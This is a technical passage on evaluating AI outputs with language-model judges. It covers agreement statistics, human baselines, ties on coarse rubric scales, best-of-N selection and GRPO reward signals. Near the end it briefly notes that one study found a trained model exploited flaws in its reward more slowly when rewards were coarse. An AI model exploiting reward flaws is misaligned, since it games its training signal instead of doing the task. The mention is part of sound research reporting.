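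The strict judge is better for most purposes, because adding one point to each of its scores makes them match the human scores exactly. No such correction would help the erratic judge, even though it has higher exact agreement and a higher Cohen's kappa. Reporting weighted kappa together with the average difference between judge and human scores lets readers tell the two kinds of error apart. The average difference matters most when the scores have to clear a pass mark.

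Statistics that correct for chance also depend on how much the responses vary. Suppose two graders both call 90 of 100 responses useful and disagree on the other ten, with each grader calling five of them useful. They agree 90% of the time, but kappa is −0.05, because two graders who each call 95% of responses useful would agree 90.5% of the time by chance. Researchers often describe a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial", following a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch. A grader whose kappa is in that range on a varied set of responses could fall below it on a more uniform set.

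### The human baseline in HelpSteer2

Agreement between people is the usual benchmark for a judge, but it isn't a fixed quantity. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, engaged about 1,000 annotators in the United States for the successor to NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset. At least three of them rated each response from 0 to 4 on the same five attributes as before. Quadratic weighted kappa between annotators rose at each stage of the work:

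| Stage | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Correctness | Complexity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.342 | 0.472 | 0.293 | 0.169 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.536 | 0.715 | 0.416 | 0.387 |
| After final filtering | 0.791 | 0.548 | 0.793 | 0.427 | 0.428 |

Part of the rise came from clearer guidelines. For example, the team specified whether coherence covers earlier turns of the conversation and how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. But the team and its contractor also discarded ratings. If the first three annotators differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness, two more rated the response, and the team kept the three ratings that agreed best. The contractor removed annotators who often disagreed with others. The team also dropped about 10% of the samples because their helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points. The published dataset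 excludes about half of the annotations.

Keeping only the ratings that agree raises measured agreement, whether or not anyone grades better. Suppose three annotators rate a response 0, 3 and 3 for helpfulness, and two more rate it 1 and 3. The team would keep the three 3s, and the dataset would show perfect agreement on that response, although two of the five annotators thought it was nearly useless.

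The final filter in the table used only the helpfulness ratings. It raised kappa by 0.085 for helpfulness and by 0.078 for correctness, which closely tracks helpfulness in this dataset (a correlation of 0.94). Kappa for complexity and verbosity rose by about 0.01. The published figures don't show how much of the earlier gain, from 0.465 to 0.706, came from clearer guidelines and how much came from discarding ratings.

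Discarding doubtful ratings makes sense for training data, since contradictory labels can make training less effective. But 0.791 is too high as a human baseline, because it measures agreement only among the ratings that were kept. Two annotators chosen at random would agree less, so a judge that reaches 0.7 on new responses could be doing as well as a typical annotator.

Verbosity had a lower kappa than helpfulness because its ratings varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points compared with 1.27, which raised chance agreement. The kappas and standard deviations imply that annotators typically disagreed by roughly 0.7 to 0.9 points on both attributes, so the lower kappa doesn't mean that they were worse at grading verbosity.

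### Judges agree with one another more than with people

Many evaluations use several judges and treat their agreement as a sign that the scores are right. Two studies from 2026 suggest that this is unsafe. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared four judges on seven sets of material with ordered levels. Three were language models (Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), and the fourth was Jev, a commercial model of the same kind as the Decider. The figures are average quadratic weighted kappas:

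| Material | Judge with judge | Judge with human label | One person with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE (learners' essays) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| FED (single dialogue turns) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| FED (whole dialogues) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| HelpSteer2 (assistant responses) | 0.66 | 0.31 | not available |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| USR (replies about a topic) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
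| USR (replies in a persona) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

On all seven sets, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. Even two perfect judges would do the same, because human labels contain random error, so this result alone doesn't show that the judges were wrong. On four of the six sets with several raters, the judges matched the labels better than one rater matched the average of the others. This comparison slightly favours the judges, because the labels they were compared with averaged one more rating.

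Individual errors give better evidence of shared mistakes. On the 84 verdicts that Jev got wrong with the most confidence, 12 from each set, the three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). Judges with independent errors would have done so 50.3% of the time, given how often each of them made the same mistake elsewhere. But of the 72 errors on sets with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed, so some of Jev's answers may have been reasonable grades.

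Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, include the comparison with human agreement from the start. Their main test used 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, scored each answer. The figures are average correlations between pairs of graders:

| Criterion | Judge with judge | Judge with person | Person with person |
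|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |

On the first two criteria, judges were as consistent with one another as people were, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% as high as people's agreement with one another. If judges and people shared one view of quality and differed only through random error, the correlations for linguistic acceptability among judges, among people, and between the two groups would all be about 0.36. After the standard correction for random error, the correlation between the judges' common view and the people's common view is only about 0.58. For task quality, which depends on constraints that a grader can verify, the same calculation gives 0.83.

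That supports the idea that judges do better when they have something definite to check, but task quality was the only criterion of its kind. The gap between judge–judge and judge–human correlation also varied by language: it was 0.227 in Bengali and 0.005 in Telugu.

The choice of human comparison can change whether judges appear to agree with people more than people agree with each other. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared judges with the average of the three people's scores, the correlation on task quality rose from 0.418 to 0.519, above the 0.474 between two people. These last two figures aren't directly comparable, because an average is less noisy than one person's score. A fair comparison sets one person aside and compares both that person and the judge with the average of the other two.

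Under that method, averaging more judges improved agreement with people, but on linguistic acceptability the judges still fell short of one person. The paper reports its results as angles, which are converted to correlations here. A single judge had a correlation of about 0.25 with the two-person average, five averaged judges had 0.38, and an extrapolation to unlimited judges gives 0.40. The person set aside had 0.43, so averaging closed most of the gap. On task quality, two averaged judges were enough to exceed the person's correlation.

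### Judges that matched experts

A judge can match people on a scale with several levels. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, had GPT-5.4 mini grade how well a formula proposed by an AI system recovered a hidden one. The five levels were:

1. Unrelated or invalid.
2. The relevant variables or trend only.
3. The published basic form of the law.
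4. The basic form and most of the added terms.
5. The complete structure.

Five researchers graded 135 of the formulas that the judge graded, without seeing its grades. The judge's quadratic weighted kappa with their majority grade was 0.84. Between pairs of researchers, kappa averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.74 to 0.90. The judge matched the majority grade exactly on 66.7% of the formulas and was within one level on 98.5%.

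Two features of the test make the judge look slightly better than it is. The test compared the judge with the majority of five experts, but compared the experts with one another individually. Huang and colleagues also sampled about equally from each level, which increases the variation and therefore kappa. The task probably contributed more to the good result. The judge had the correct formula, could run code to test the submission, and used levels that describe which parts of the formula are present. Few criteria for assistant responses are this concrete, but rubric writers can make them more concrete.

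Other results are mixed. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a user's phone, reports a kappa of 0.89 between judge and human on its rubric criteria and 0.91 between two judges, so the two levels of agreement are nearly equal. In *PAST-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, two of the researchers gave scores within 0.25 of each other on 97.9% of 48 samples, while the judge's score was within 0.25 of their average on only 68.8%. The researchers were on the team that built the test, so they may have shared an understanding of the rubric that the judge couldn't get from its text.

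### Partial fulfilment

Model judges and people often disagree about responses that partly meet a criterion, but studies differ on who is stricter. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans and graded the plans against lists of requirements. Human experts tended to mark a requirement as satisfied if the plan addressed it even imperfectly, and by that standard the trained model's plans satisfied 79.8% of the requirements. The automatic grader was much stricter. It checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws, and marked the requirement as not satisfied if it found a single violation.

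Suppose a plan must include a control group and mentions one without giving its size. An expert in that study would probably accept this, while the automatic grader would probably reject it as too vague. The difference comes from their instructions, so it doesn't show that language models are strict by nature. Goel and colleagues found that the smaller models they could run themselves were often too lenient when grading the requirements directly, and corrected this by making the models list the plan's weaknesses first. Even when three leading models used the guidelines from the human study, their majority verdict had a kappa of only 0.297 with the human consensus.

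A judge can also be more lenient than people because it applies a different standard. *PsychoSafe* (2026) studied refusals that draw on psychology. On 50 responses, the judge's scores for psychological grounding averaged 0.56 points higher than one human rater's and 0.94 points higher than another's. The paper suggests that the raters compared each response with psychological theory in general, while the judge assessed whether it was reasonable given how little the user had said. The paper leaves open which standard is better.

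In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, by contrast, all four judges gave lower scores than people did on six of the seven sets. On the learners' essays, 36.3% of the human grades were at the top two levels, compared with no more than 4.2% for any of the judges. The researchers suspect that the human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria.

These studies can't show whether judges are generally too strict or too lenient, because the judges and the human graders were often following different rules. A developer can remove much of the doubt by stating in the rubric which level a partly fulfilled request gets. For example, a response with two of three requested examples could get the middle level, however good the two are. The developer can then use a few graded borderline responses to check whether the judge follows the rule.

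### When two levels are both defensible

Even careful graders with a good rubric would still disagree sometimes. Suppose a user asks how to reset a router, and the assistant gives correct instructions for the most common model only. The response could be "useful" or "highly useful", depending on which router the user owns and what "highly" means, so a single grader might consider both levels reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It differs from ordinary disagreement, in which each grader is sure of a different level.

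Most studies tell graders to choose exactly one level, which hides the difference. Call the two levels 3 and 4, and imagine two groups of people grading the router response:

- In the first group, half the people think only a 3 is right and half think only a 4 is right.
- In the second group, everyone thinks both are right and picks one at random.

Both groups give half 3s and half 4s, but a judge that gives a 4 contradicts half of the first group and nobody in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model of how people choose, single choices can't show which levels each person would have accepted unless the scale has an answer for every case, including "both". A four-level scale would need seven answers, one for each level and one for each pair of neighbouring levels.

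Using a single "correct" label adds to the problem because it treats an arbitrary choice as the standard. Suppose people and a judge all accept both 3 and 4 for the router response, but people usually pick 3 and the judge usually picks 4. The label is then 3, and the study counts the judge's 4 as an error even though they all agree that both levels are acceptable. A different judge that considers a 4 plainly wrong would match the label every time, despite disagreeing with people about whether a 4 is acceptable.

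The way average human scores are rounded into labels can change a grader's measured bias. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 46.8% of the average human scores for the essays fell exactly halfway between two levels. One version of the Decider scored 0.46 levels too low on average when halves were rounded up, but had almost no bias when they were rounded down.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. They compared single choices, where a grader picks one answer, with response sets, where a grader marks every answer that could reasonably apply. Judges chosen for their agreement with single choices performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight models, the best judge of toxicity by response sets ranked second from last by single choices.

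The 31% is a worst case and rests partly on assumptions. The existing datasets contained only people's single choices, so the researchers had to simulate their response sets. They varied how often a person who chose one answer would also have accepted the other, within the wide range they had measured for the judges. For the fluency of summaries, the estimates ran from 0.1 to 0.53, depending on the judge. On some tasks, both methods picked the same judge.

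The easiest remedy is to say in the rubric what to do when two levels fit, such as choosing the lower one. People and judges then resolve doubtful cases the same way, although the scores still don't show which cases were doubtful. If no rule is suitable, graders can mark all the levels they would accept, and the developer can compare the share of people who accept each level with the share of repeated runs in which the judge accepts it. Marking several levels takes people more effort, but they may only need to do it for a sample of items. In the simulations, using 100 items graded both ways to correct the rest of the data worked almost as well as collecting complete response sets.

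### Agreement for the wrong reason

High agreement with people, even when measured fairly, doesn't prove that a judge grades the intended quality. The long answers in LFQA came from either ChatGPT or Reddit users. A baseline in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that used only the source of each answer predicted 68.1% of the human labels exactly. The judges scored between 65.0% and 71.7%, and none differed significantly from the baseline. A judge could therefore do well on this set by recognising ChatGPT's style.

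HelpSteer2 has a similar weakness. Its correctness and helpfulness ratings are so closely related that a judge could match the correctness labels by grading overall helpfulness. Agreement on both criteria therefore wouldn't show that the judge had measured them separately.

To test validity more directly, a developer can change one quality of a response and keep the rest the same. Adding an irrelevant paragraph should lower the relevance score but not the score for level of detail, and replacing a correct date with a wrong one should lower usefulness but not relevance. Changing only the style should change none of the four scores. A judge that fails these tests isn't applying the criteria as written, even if it agrees with people on average.

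## What coarse scores lose

A rubric has only a few levels, so even a judge that applies every criterion correctly gives the same score to some responses that differ in quality. If two responses both get an 8, nobody can tell from the scores which one the judge would have preferred. Renumbering the levels or fitting them to human grades doesn't help, because any formula that uses only the score gives both responses the same result.

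The quality lost to a tie depends on how much better the best tied answer is than the others. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* describes four answers to one prompt with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, picking one at random yields an average quality of 0.74, which is 0.16 below the best answer. If the best answer's quality were only 0.71, the loss would be less than 0.02.

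DeepSeek penalizes a tie for the top score as much as choosing the wrong response when it trains DeepSeek-GRM. When the judge scores several responses, Liu and colleagues give it a reward of 1 only if the best response scores strictly higher than all the others, and −1 otherwise.

### Measuring the loss

Three related numbers describe how coarse a set of scores is. All of them start from p, the share of responses that receive each score:

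- The tie probability is the chance that two randomly chosen responses have the same score, or the sum of p² over all scores.
- The effective number of levels is 1 divided by the tie probability. Ten equally used levels give a tie probability of 0.1 and therefore 10 effective levels.
- Entropy is the average information in a score, or the sum of p × log₂(1/p). Its unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

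Suppose a judge grades on a scale from 1 to 10 but gives only scores from 6 to 9:

| Score | Share (p) | p² | p × log₂(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.332 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.464 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.500 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.464 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.34 | 1.76 |

The tie probability is 0.34, so this ten-point scale has about 2.9 effective levels (1/0.34). Each score carries 1.76 bits, compared with 3.32 bits (log₂ 10) if the judge used all ten scores equally often. Entropy also gives an effective number of levels, 2^1.76 or about 3.4. This count is never lower than the one based on ties, because it gives rarely used scores more weight.

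None of these numbers measures accuracy. A judge that chose scores from 1 to 10 at random would have the full ten effective levels and 3.32 bits of entropy, but its scores would contain no information about quality.

The tie probability also does not reflect where on the scale ties fall, which matters when a developer wants the single best response. If four responses received independent scores with the shares in the table, two or more would tie for first place 54% of the time. Reversing the shares, so that 9 is the rarest score and 7 the most common, leaves the tie probability at 0.34 but reduces ties for first place to 42%. A judge whose scores cluster near the top of the scale is therefore particularly bad at identifying a single best response.

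### Five formats for the same responses

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, measured how the scoring format affects ties. They took 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, the dataset that GPT-4 had already graded, and had three judges score all of them in five formats:

- Yes or no: the judge accepts or rejects the response.
- 1–5: the judge rates the response from very poor to excellent.
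- 0–100: the judge gives a whole number, where 0 is unusable and 100 is flawless.
- Anchored: the judge compares the response with one fixed response to the same prompt and gives one of five verdicts, from much better to much worse.
- Tournament: the judge compares every pair of responses to the prompt once, and a response's score is its average result.

The judges were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. They answered without reasoning first, and the software always took the most likely token. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the three. Its last column shows how often the top-scored response was also one that GPT-4 had rated best, with ties broken at random. Choosing a response at random would succeed 36% of the time.

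| Format | Tie probability | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score | Chose a response GPT-4 rated best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.50–0.58 | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1–5 | 0.24–0.30 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0–100 | 0.10–0.14 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |
| Anchored | 0.26–0.37 | 2.7–3.9 | 23–67% | 40–53% |
| Tournament | 0.04–0.07 | 13.8–27.7 | 4–10% | 38–54% |

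The 0–100 scale has about twenty times as many levels as the 1–5 scale, but only two to three times as many effective levels. It had 7 to 10 effective levels as measured by tie probability and 9 to 12 as measured by entropy. Each judge used 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores, and between 75% and nearly 100% of its scores were multiples of five. DeepSeek gave 70% of the responses one of just four scores (85, 75, 45 or 65).

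Counting distinct scores would have made the scale look finer than it was, because a score that appears once counts as much as one that appears thousands of times. The count also depends on how many responses are scored. When the researchers kept a random third of the responses, DeepSeek's count fell from 37 to 28, but the effective number of levels stayed at 7.0.

The yes-or-no format lost the most. Two or more responses tied for the top verdict on 77–78% of prompts, so most selections were random picks among tied responses. This did less damage than the tie rate suggests because the accepted responses were better on average than the rejected ones. With DeepSeek as judge, the chosen response was among GPT-4's top choices 51% of the time with yes-or-no verdicts and 61% with 0–100 scores.

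The tournament had the fewest ties, but its extra levels contained a good deal of error. The first response in the list always appeared first in the prompt, so any position bias carried over into the scores. On prompts with four responses, Nemotron chose the first in the list 67.5% of the time, and DeepSeek chose the last 44.6% of the time. Without position bias, both figures would be about 25%.

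Gondara and colleagues conclude that the number of ties depends almost entirely on the scoring format. In their data, format accounted for 97% of the variation in tie probability and the judge for 0.4%. They acknowledge that part of this effect is arithmetic, because the tie probability on a scale with K levels can't be below 1/K. Judges can still differ greatly on the same scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which tests judges on research-level mathematics, two GPT-OSS models spread their scores across much of a 1–10 scale, while two Qwen3 models mostly gave scores near 10. Developers should therefore measure ties with the judge they plan to use and the kind of responses it will grade.

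### Training on the selected responses

The same study also used the scores to select training data. For each format, the researchers kept DeepSeek's top-scored response to every prompt, breaking ties at random, and then kept the top 10%, 25% or 50% of those. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B on each selection and on comparison sets, such as randomly chosen responses or the longest ones. Three runs per condition produced 66 models. Four other judges then compared the models' answers to 300 new prompts with the answers GPT-4 had rated best.

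At the 50% setting, models trained on responses chosen with the 1–5 scale had a win rate 5 to 11 points higher than models trained on randomly chosen responses, depending on the judge. But the results did not show that any format was better than another. The few significant differences between formats each appeared with only one of the four judges.

Some formats may still be better than others. The smallest differences the experiment could reliably detect were about 3 to 5 points, and it ruled out only differences larger than 6 to 11 points. Yes-or-no selection scored below the 1–5 scale in all 12 comparisons and below the 0–100 scale in 11 of 12. These results are weaker evidence than 12 independent comparisons would be, because they come from four judges assessing the same models at three settings.

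The formats selected very different responses. At the 10% setting, the selections from two formats overlapped by an average of only 2% (responses in both, as a share of those in either). The trained models may have turned out similar because the dataset contained many responses good enough to learn from, so the judge's choice among them made little difference. The experiment used one dataset, one judge for selection and one small model, and it did not test whether selecting by GPT-4's own ratings would have done better.

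### How Kendall's tau can hide ties

Researchers often check a judge with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that looks at every pair of responses. A pair is concordant if the judge and the reference order it the same way, and discordant if they order it in opposite ways. The two common versions differ in how they treat ties:

tau-a = (concordant − discordant) / all pairs

tau-b = (concordant − discordant) / √(pairs the judge doesn't tie × pairs the reference doesn't tie).

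Gondara and colleagues give an example with three responses whose reference ranking is a, then b, then c. A yes-or-no judge accepts a and b and rejects c. It orders two of the three pairs correctly and ties the third, so tau-a is 2/3. Tau-b divides 2 by √(2 × 3), or about 2.45, which gives 0.82. But a developer who uses this judge to pick the best response has to choose between a and b at random, and so picks a only half the time.

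Tau-b divides by a smaller number when the judge ties more pairs, which largely excuses the judge for pairs it didn't order. That is reasonable for measuring whether two gradings are associated, but someone who has to pick one response gets no help from a tie. With DeepSeek as judge, the two versions ranked the formats in opposite orders:

| Format | tau-a | tau-b | Chose a response GPT-4 rated best |
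|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.222 | 0.548 | 50.5% |
| 1–5 | 0.344 | 0.527 | 58.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.384 | 0.515 | 60.7% |

A developer who relied on tau-b would have chosen the format that was worst at selection. Tau-b is also undefined when a judge gives every response to a prompt the same score, because its denominator is zero. Leaving such prompts out of the average would hide the worst ties.

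Tau-a can also understate how well a judge picks the best response. A judge that ranks the three responses a, c, b gets only 1/3 on both versions of tau, but it picks a, the best response, every time. The most direct measure is how often the judge picks the best response, with ties broken at random.

### Choosing the best of several responses

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested this kind of selection on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models, each with a reference score. GPT-5 graded each response on its own, on a scale from 0 to 100. The main measure was recovery, which is how much of the possible improvement over random choice the judge achieved. Always picking the best response would give 100%.

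The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept, but its recovery was only 21.0%. It found the best response on 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for a random choice. Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts, and within prompts it was 0.27. The judge and the reference agreed fairly well about which prompts had produced good answers overall, but that agreement doesn't help identify the best of four answers to one prompt.

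Ties made the problem worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and tied 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt, while 16% tied in the reference scores. If GPT-5 had used 20 scores equally often, only 5% of pairs would have tied. A 67% tie rate is equivalent to using about 1.5 scores equally often within a prompt. The number is this low because GPT-5 used most of its range to separate one prompt from another. When it gave two responses different scores, it agreed with the reference 68% of the time. Counting each tie as half right lowers that figure to 55%.

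The study then checked whether GPT-5 could have ordered the tied responses. On 7,000 pairs, it compared preferences derived from the separate scores with the judge's verdict when it saw both responses together:

| Method | Pairs tied | Correct choices, counting a tie as half | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

On 3,662 of these pairs, the separate scores tied but the reference scores differed. Direct comparison produced a winner on nearly all of them and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66% for pairs with close reference scores to 94% for pairs with scores far apart. The judge could therefore detect differences that its separate scores missed. A longer scale might not have captured them, since GPT-5 already had 101 possible scores and used about a fifth of them.

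These recovery rates are higher than they would be on similar responses alone, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response that was easy to reject. Direct comparison also lost its advantage in a stricter test, in which the judge compared all six pairs among four responses and then chose one. With GPT-4.1 mini, recovery was 12.3% for direct comparison and 26.2% for separate scores. With GPT-5, it was 68.6% and 79.8%. The test is weak evidence because it covered only 100 prompts for GPT-4.1 mini and 40 for GPT-5, but it is a reason not to assume that the gains on single pairs carry over to choices among more responses.

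Recovery also varied widely between judges. On a shared set of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 recovered 69.4% with separate scores, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 47.7% and Llama 3.3 70B recovered 18.6%. The 21% from the main test is near the low end of this range, so it shouldn't be taken as typical of current judges.

Adjusting the scores afterwards did not help. The study fitted each judge's scores to the reference with a curve that never reverses their order. This raised the overall correlation by an average of 23% across the five judges but left recovery almost unchanged. Adding response length to the adjustment broke many ties and raised recovery by 2.6 points. However, agreement with the reference on the pairs the scores separated fell by 3.7 points, because length was a poor guide to which response was better.

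*Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026) describes a competition for automatic judges in which one team named ties as a major source of error for judges that give a single overall score.

### Ties in training rewards

In reinforcement learning, coarse scores can remove the training signal or exaggerate it. A popular method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek also used to train DeepSeek-GRM, has the model write several responses to each prompt. It then compares each response's reward with the others in the group:

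advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The software adds a tiny constant to the divisor, so a group with identical rewards gets advantages of 0 instead of an error. For groups of four, the advantages are:

| Rewards | Advantage of the first response | Advantage of each of the others |
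|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 7, 8, 8, 8 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 2, 8, 8, 8 | −1.5 | +0.5 |

The model learns nothing from the first group, even if one response was clearly better than the rest. In the second group, a response that scored one point lower gets the same large penalty as one that scored six points lower. If the judge's underlying scores for the four responses were 7.4, 7.6, 7.7 and 7.8, rounding turned the small difference between the first two into the whole training signal and erased the differences among the last three.

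Whole groups tie more often when the responses are similar. Four independent scores with the shares from the earlier example would all be equal only 7% of the time, but one model's responses to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. *PAPO* (2026) found that when Qwen2.5-7B was trained with rewards that recorded only whether an answer was correct, the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%. The model's accuracy levelled off at the same time, though the loss of signal may not be the only reason.

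Ties become more common partly because the model improves. In the training runs examined in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), almost all ties occurred because every response in the group met all the criteria. Such a group contributes nothing to training, however high its scores. Long checklists only partly protect against ties. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found that 52% to 81% of criteria, depending on the dataset and model, received the same verdict for every response in a group. Those criteria added the same points to every total, so they couldn't separate the responses.

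The exaggerated penalties do most harm when the one-step difference is a grading error. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) considers eight correct responses, one of which the grader wrongly marks as a failure. That response gets an advantage of −2.47 and the others get +0.35, although all eight deserved the same. If the grader makes this mistake on 5% of correct responses, 34% of all-correct groups of eight will contain a false difference, and at 10%, 57% will. A judge that sometimes gives a 7 to a response that deserves an 8 would have the same effect. These mistakes fall on responses at random, so they tend to cancel out over many groups, but they still make training noisier.

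*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with fractional rewards. Li and colleagues trained models to recommend films and other titles, and one reward was the share of Reddit users who had suggested a title. If only one recommendation in a group matched anything, a title suggested by one user in 40 earned the same advantage as a title suggested by all 40. Training with this reward broke down on one model. On another, with extra control over list length, it did about as well as a yes-or-no reward, and dividing by the standard deviation improved results for both rewards. The paper therefore describes the exaggeration as a worst case rather than the usual outcome.

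### When fewer levels help

Finer scores avoid exact ties, but small differences still get exaggerated. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, 7.98, 8.00, 8.00 and 8.00 produce the same advantages as 7, 8, 8 and 8. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes this problem in image generation, where scoring models gave similar images nearly identical scores and GRPO magnified the gaps. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for GRPO in general: the less the rewards for a prompt vary, the more this division amplifies noise.

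*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that very fine scores can be worse than coarse ones because they separate equally good responses. In its example, a user asks for the name of someone who won at Wimbledon in 2019. The reward model Skywork gave the answer "Novak Djokovic" −1.3 and "Robert Farah" −19.3, although both won titles that year. It also scored Farah below Jack Sock (−18.8), who did not win that year. A model trained on these scores would learn to prefer some correct answers over others for no good reason.

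They recommend measuring discriminative ability, which is how often a better response gets the higher score, separately from specificity, which is how often equally good responses get the same score. A perfectly fine-grained scorer could always score the better response higher but never give equally good responses the same score. Grouping the scores into a few levels can improve specificity with little loss of discriminative ability, provided that the boundaries fall between groups of equally good responses. In their mathematical model, when a boundary runs through the middle of such a group, half of the pairs in it get different scores.

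Their method places the boundaries by estimating the uncertainty in the reward model's scores. In training tests on instruction following and mathematics, the grouped scores never gave significantly worse results than the original scores and often gave much better ones. *Echo-N1* (2025) also reports that coarse rewards worked better than continuous ones in training a model for empathetic conversation, and that the model took longer to start exploiting flaws in the reward when the rewards were coarse.

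These results support using levels whose boundaries match real differences in quality, but a rubric's fixed levels may not match them. Sometimes the number of levels hardly matters. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) trained a computer-use model with rewards of two, four, six or eight levels, and the average scores were 65.1, 65.2, 65.2 and 64.8, respectively.

### When coarseness does little harm

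A pass-or-fail decision needs only one boundary. If an assistant may send any answer that reaches the second-highest level, it doesn't matter how the judge would rank the passing answers. But the boundary has to fall between two levels. A pass mark of 7 on DeepSeek's scale falls inside the 6–8 band, so a judge can't tell from the level descriptions which responses in that band should pass.

Averages over many prompts also lose little, as long as the responses spread over several levels. A small improvement in an assistant pushes some of its answers across a boundary, so the average rises even though most individual scores stay the same. Suppose quality varies between prompts with a standard deviation of one level. Rounding to the nearest level then increases the variance of the scores by about a twelfth, so a developer needs about 8% more prompts for an equally precise average. With yes-or-no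 verdicts, the developer would need about 57% more prompts than with unrounded scores to detect a small improvement, if quality follows a normal distribution and the boundary is at its middle. If nearly all the responses fall well inside one level, though, no number of prompts will reveal a small improvement.

More prompts don't correct a judge's systematic errors either, and these can be harder to deal with on a scale of three or more levels. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that if a judge makes the same kinds of errors on every assistant, its scores are enough to rank the assistants on a two-level scale but not necessarily on a longer one. With two levels,

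share the judge passes = f + (s − f) × true share of good responses,

where s is the chance that the judge passes a good response and f is the chance that it passes a bad one. If s is 0.9 and f is 0.2, assistants with 60% and 50% good responses get pass rates of 62% and 55%. The gap is smaller but the order is right, and it stays right whenever s is larger than f.

With three levels, a judge with the same kind of consistency can rank two assistants in the wrong order. If 60% of one assistant's responses deserve a 3 and 40% deserve a 1, while all of the other's deserve a 2, the true averages are 2.2 and 2.0. A judge that grades 1s and 3s correctly but gives every 2 a 3 would produce averages of 2.2 and 3.0, and testing more prompts would make the developer more confident in the wrong order.

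## Ways to recover finer distinctions

When a judge gives two responses the same level, its probabilities for the other levels may still differ. Suppose a judge grades two responses from 1 to 5, with these probabilities:

| Response | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.2 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.7 |

The expected score is the mean of the score distribution, found by multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results. A's expected score is 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.30 = 4.2. The mean treats the steps between levels as equal, but here A would rank first under any numbering that keeps the levels in order, because it has more probability at 5 and more at 4 or above.

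Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced this probability-weighted score for LLM judges in *G-EVAL*. They had found that one number often dominated a judge's scores, and that judges mostly gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. On the SummEval summaries, weighting by probability raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. Kendall's tau for GPT-4 fell from 0.446 to 0.418. The researchers attributed the drop to the many ties among the unweighted whole-number scores, which can inflate tau.

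GPT-4 did not report token probabilities at the time, so the team ran it 20 times at a temperature of 1 and counted how often each score came up. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) uses the same workaround. With 20 runs, the averages for A and B would each have a standard error of about 0.13, which is small enough to separate 4.2 from 3.7 but not 4.2 from 4.1.

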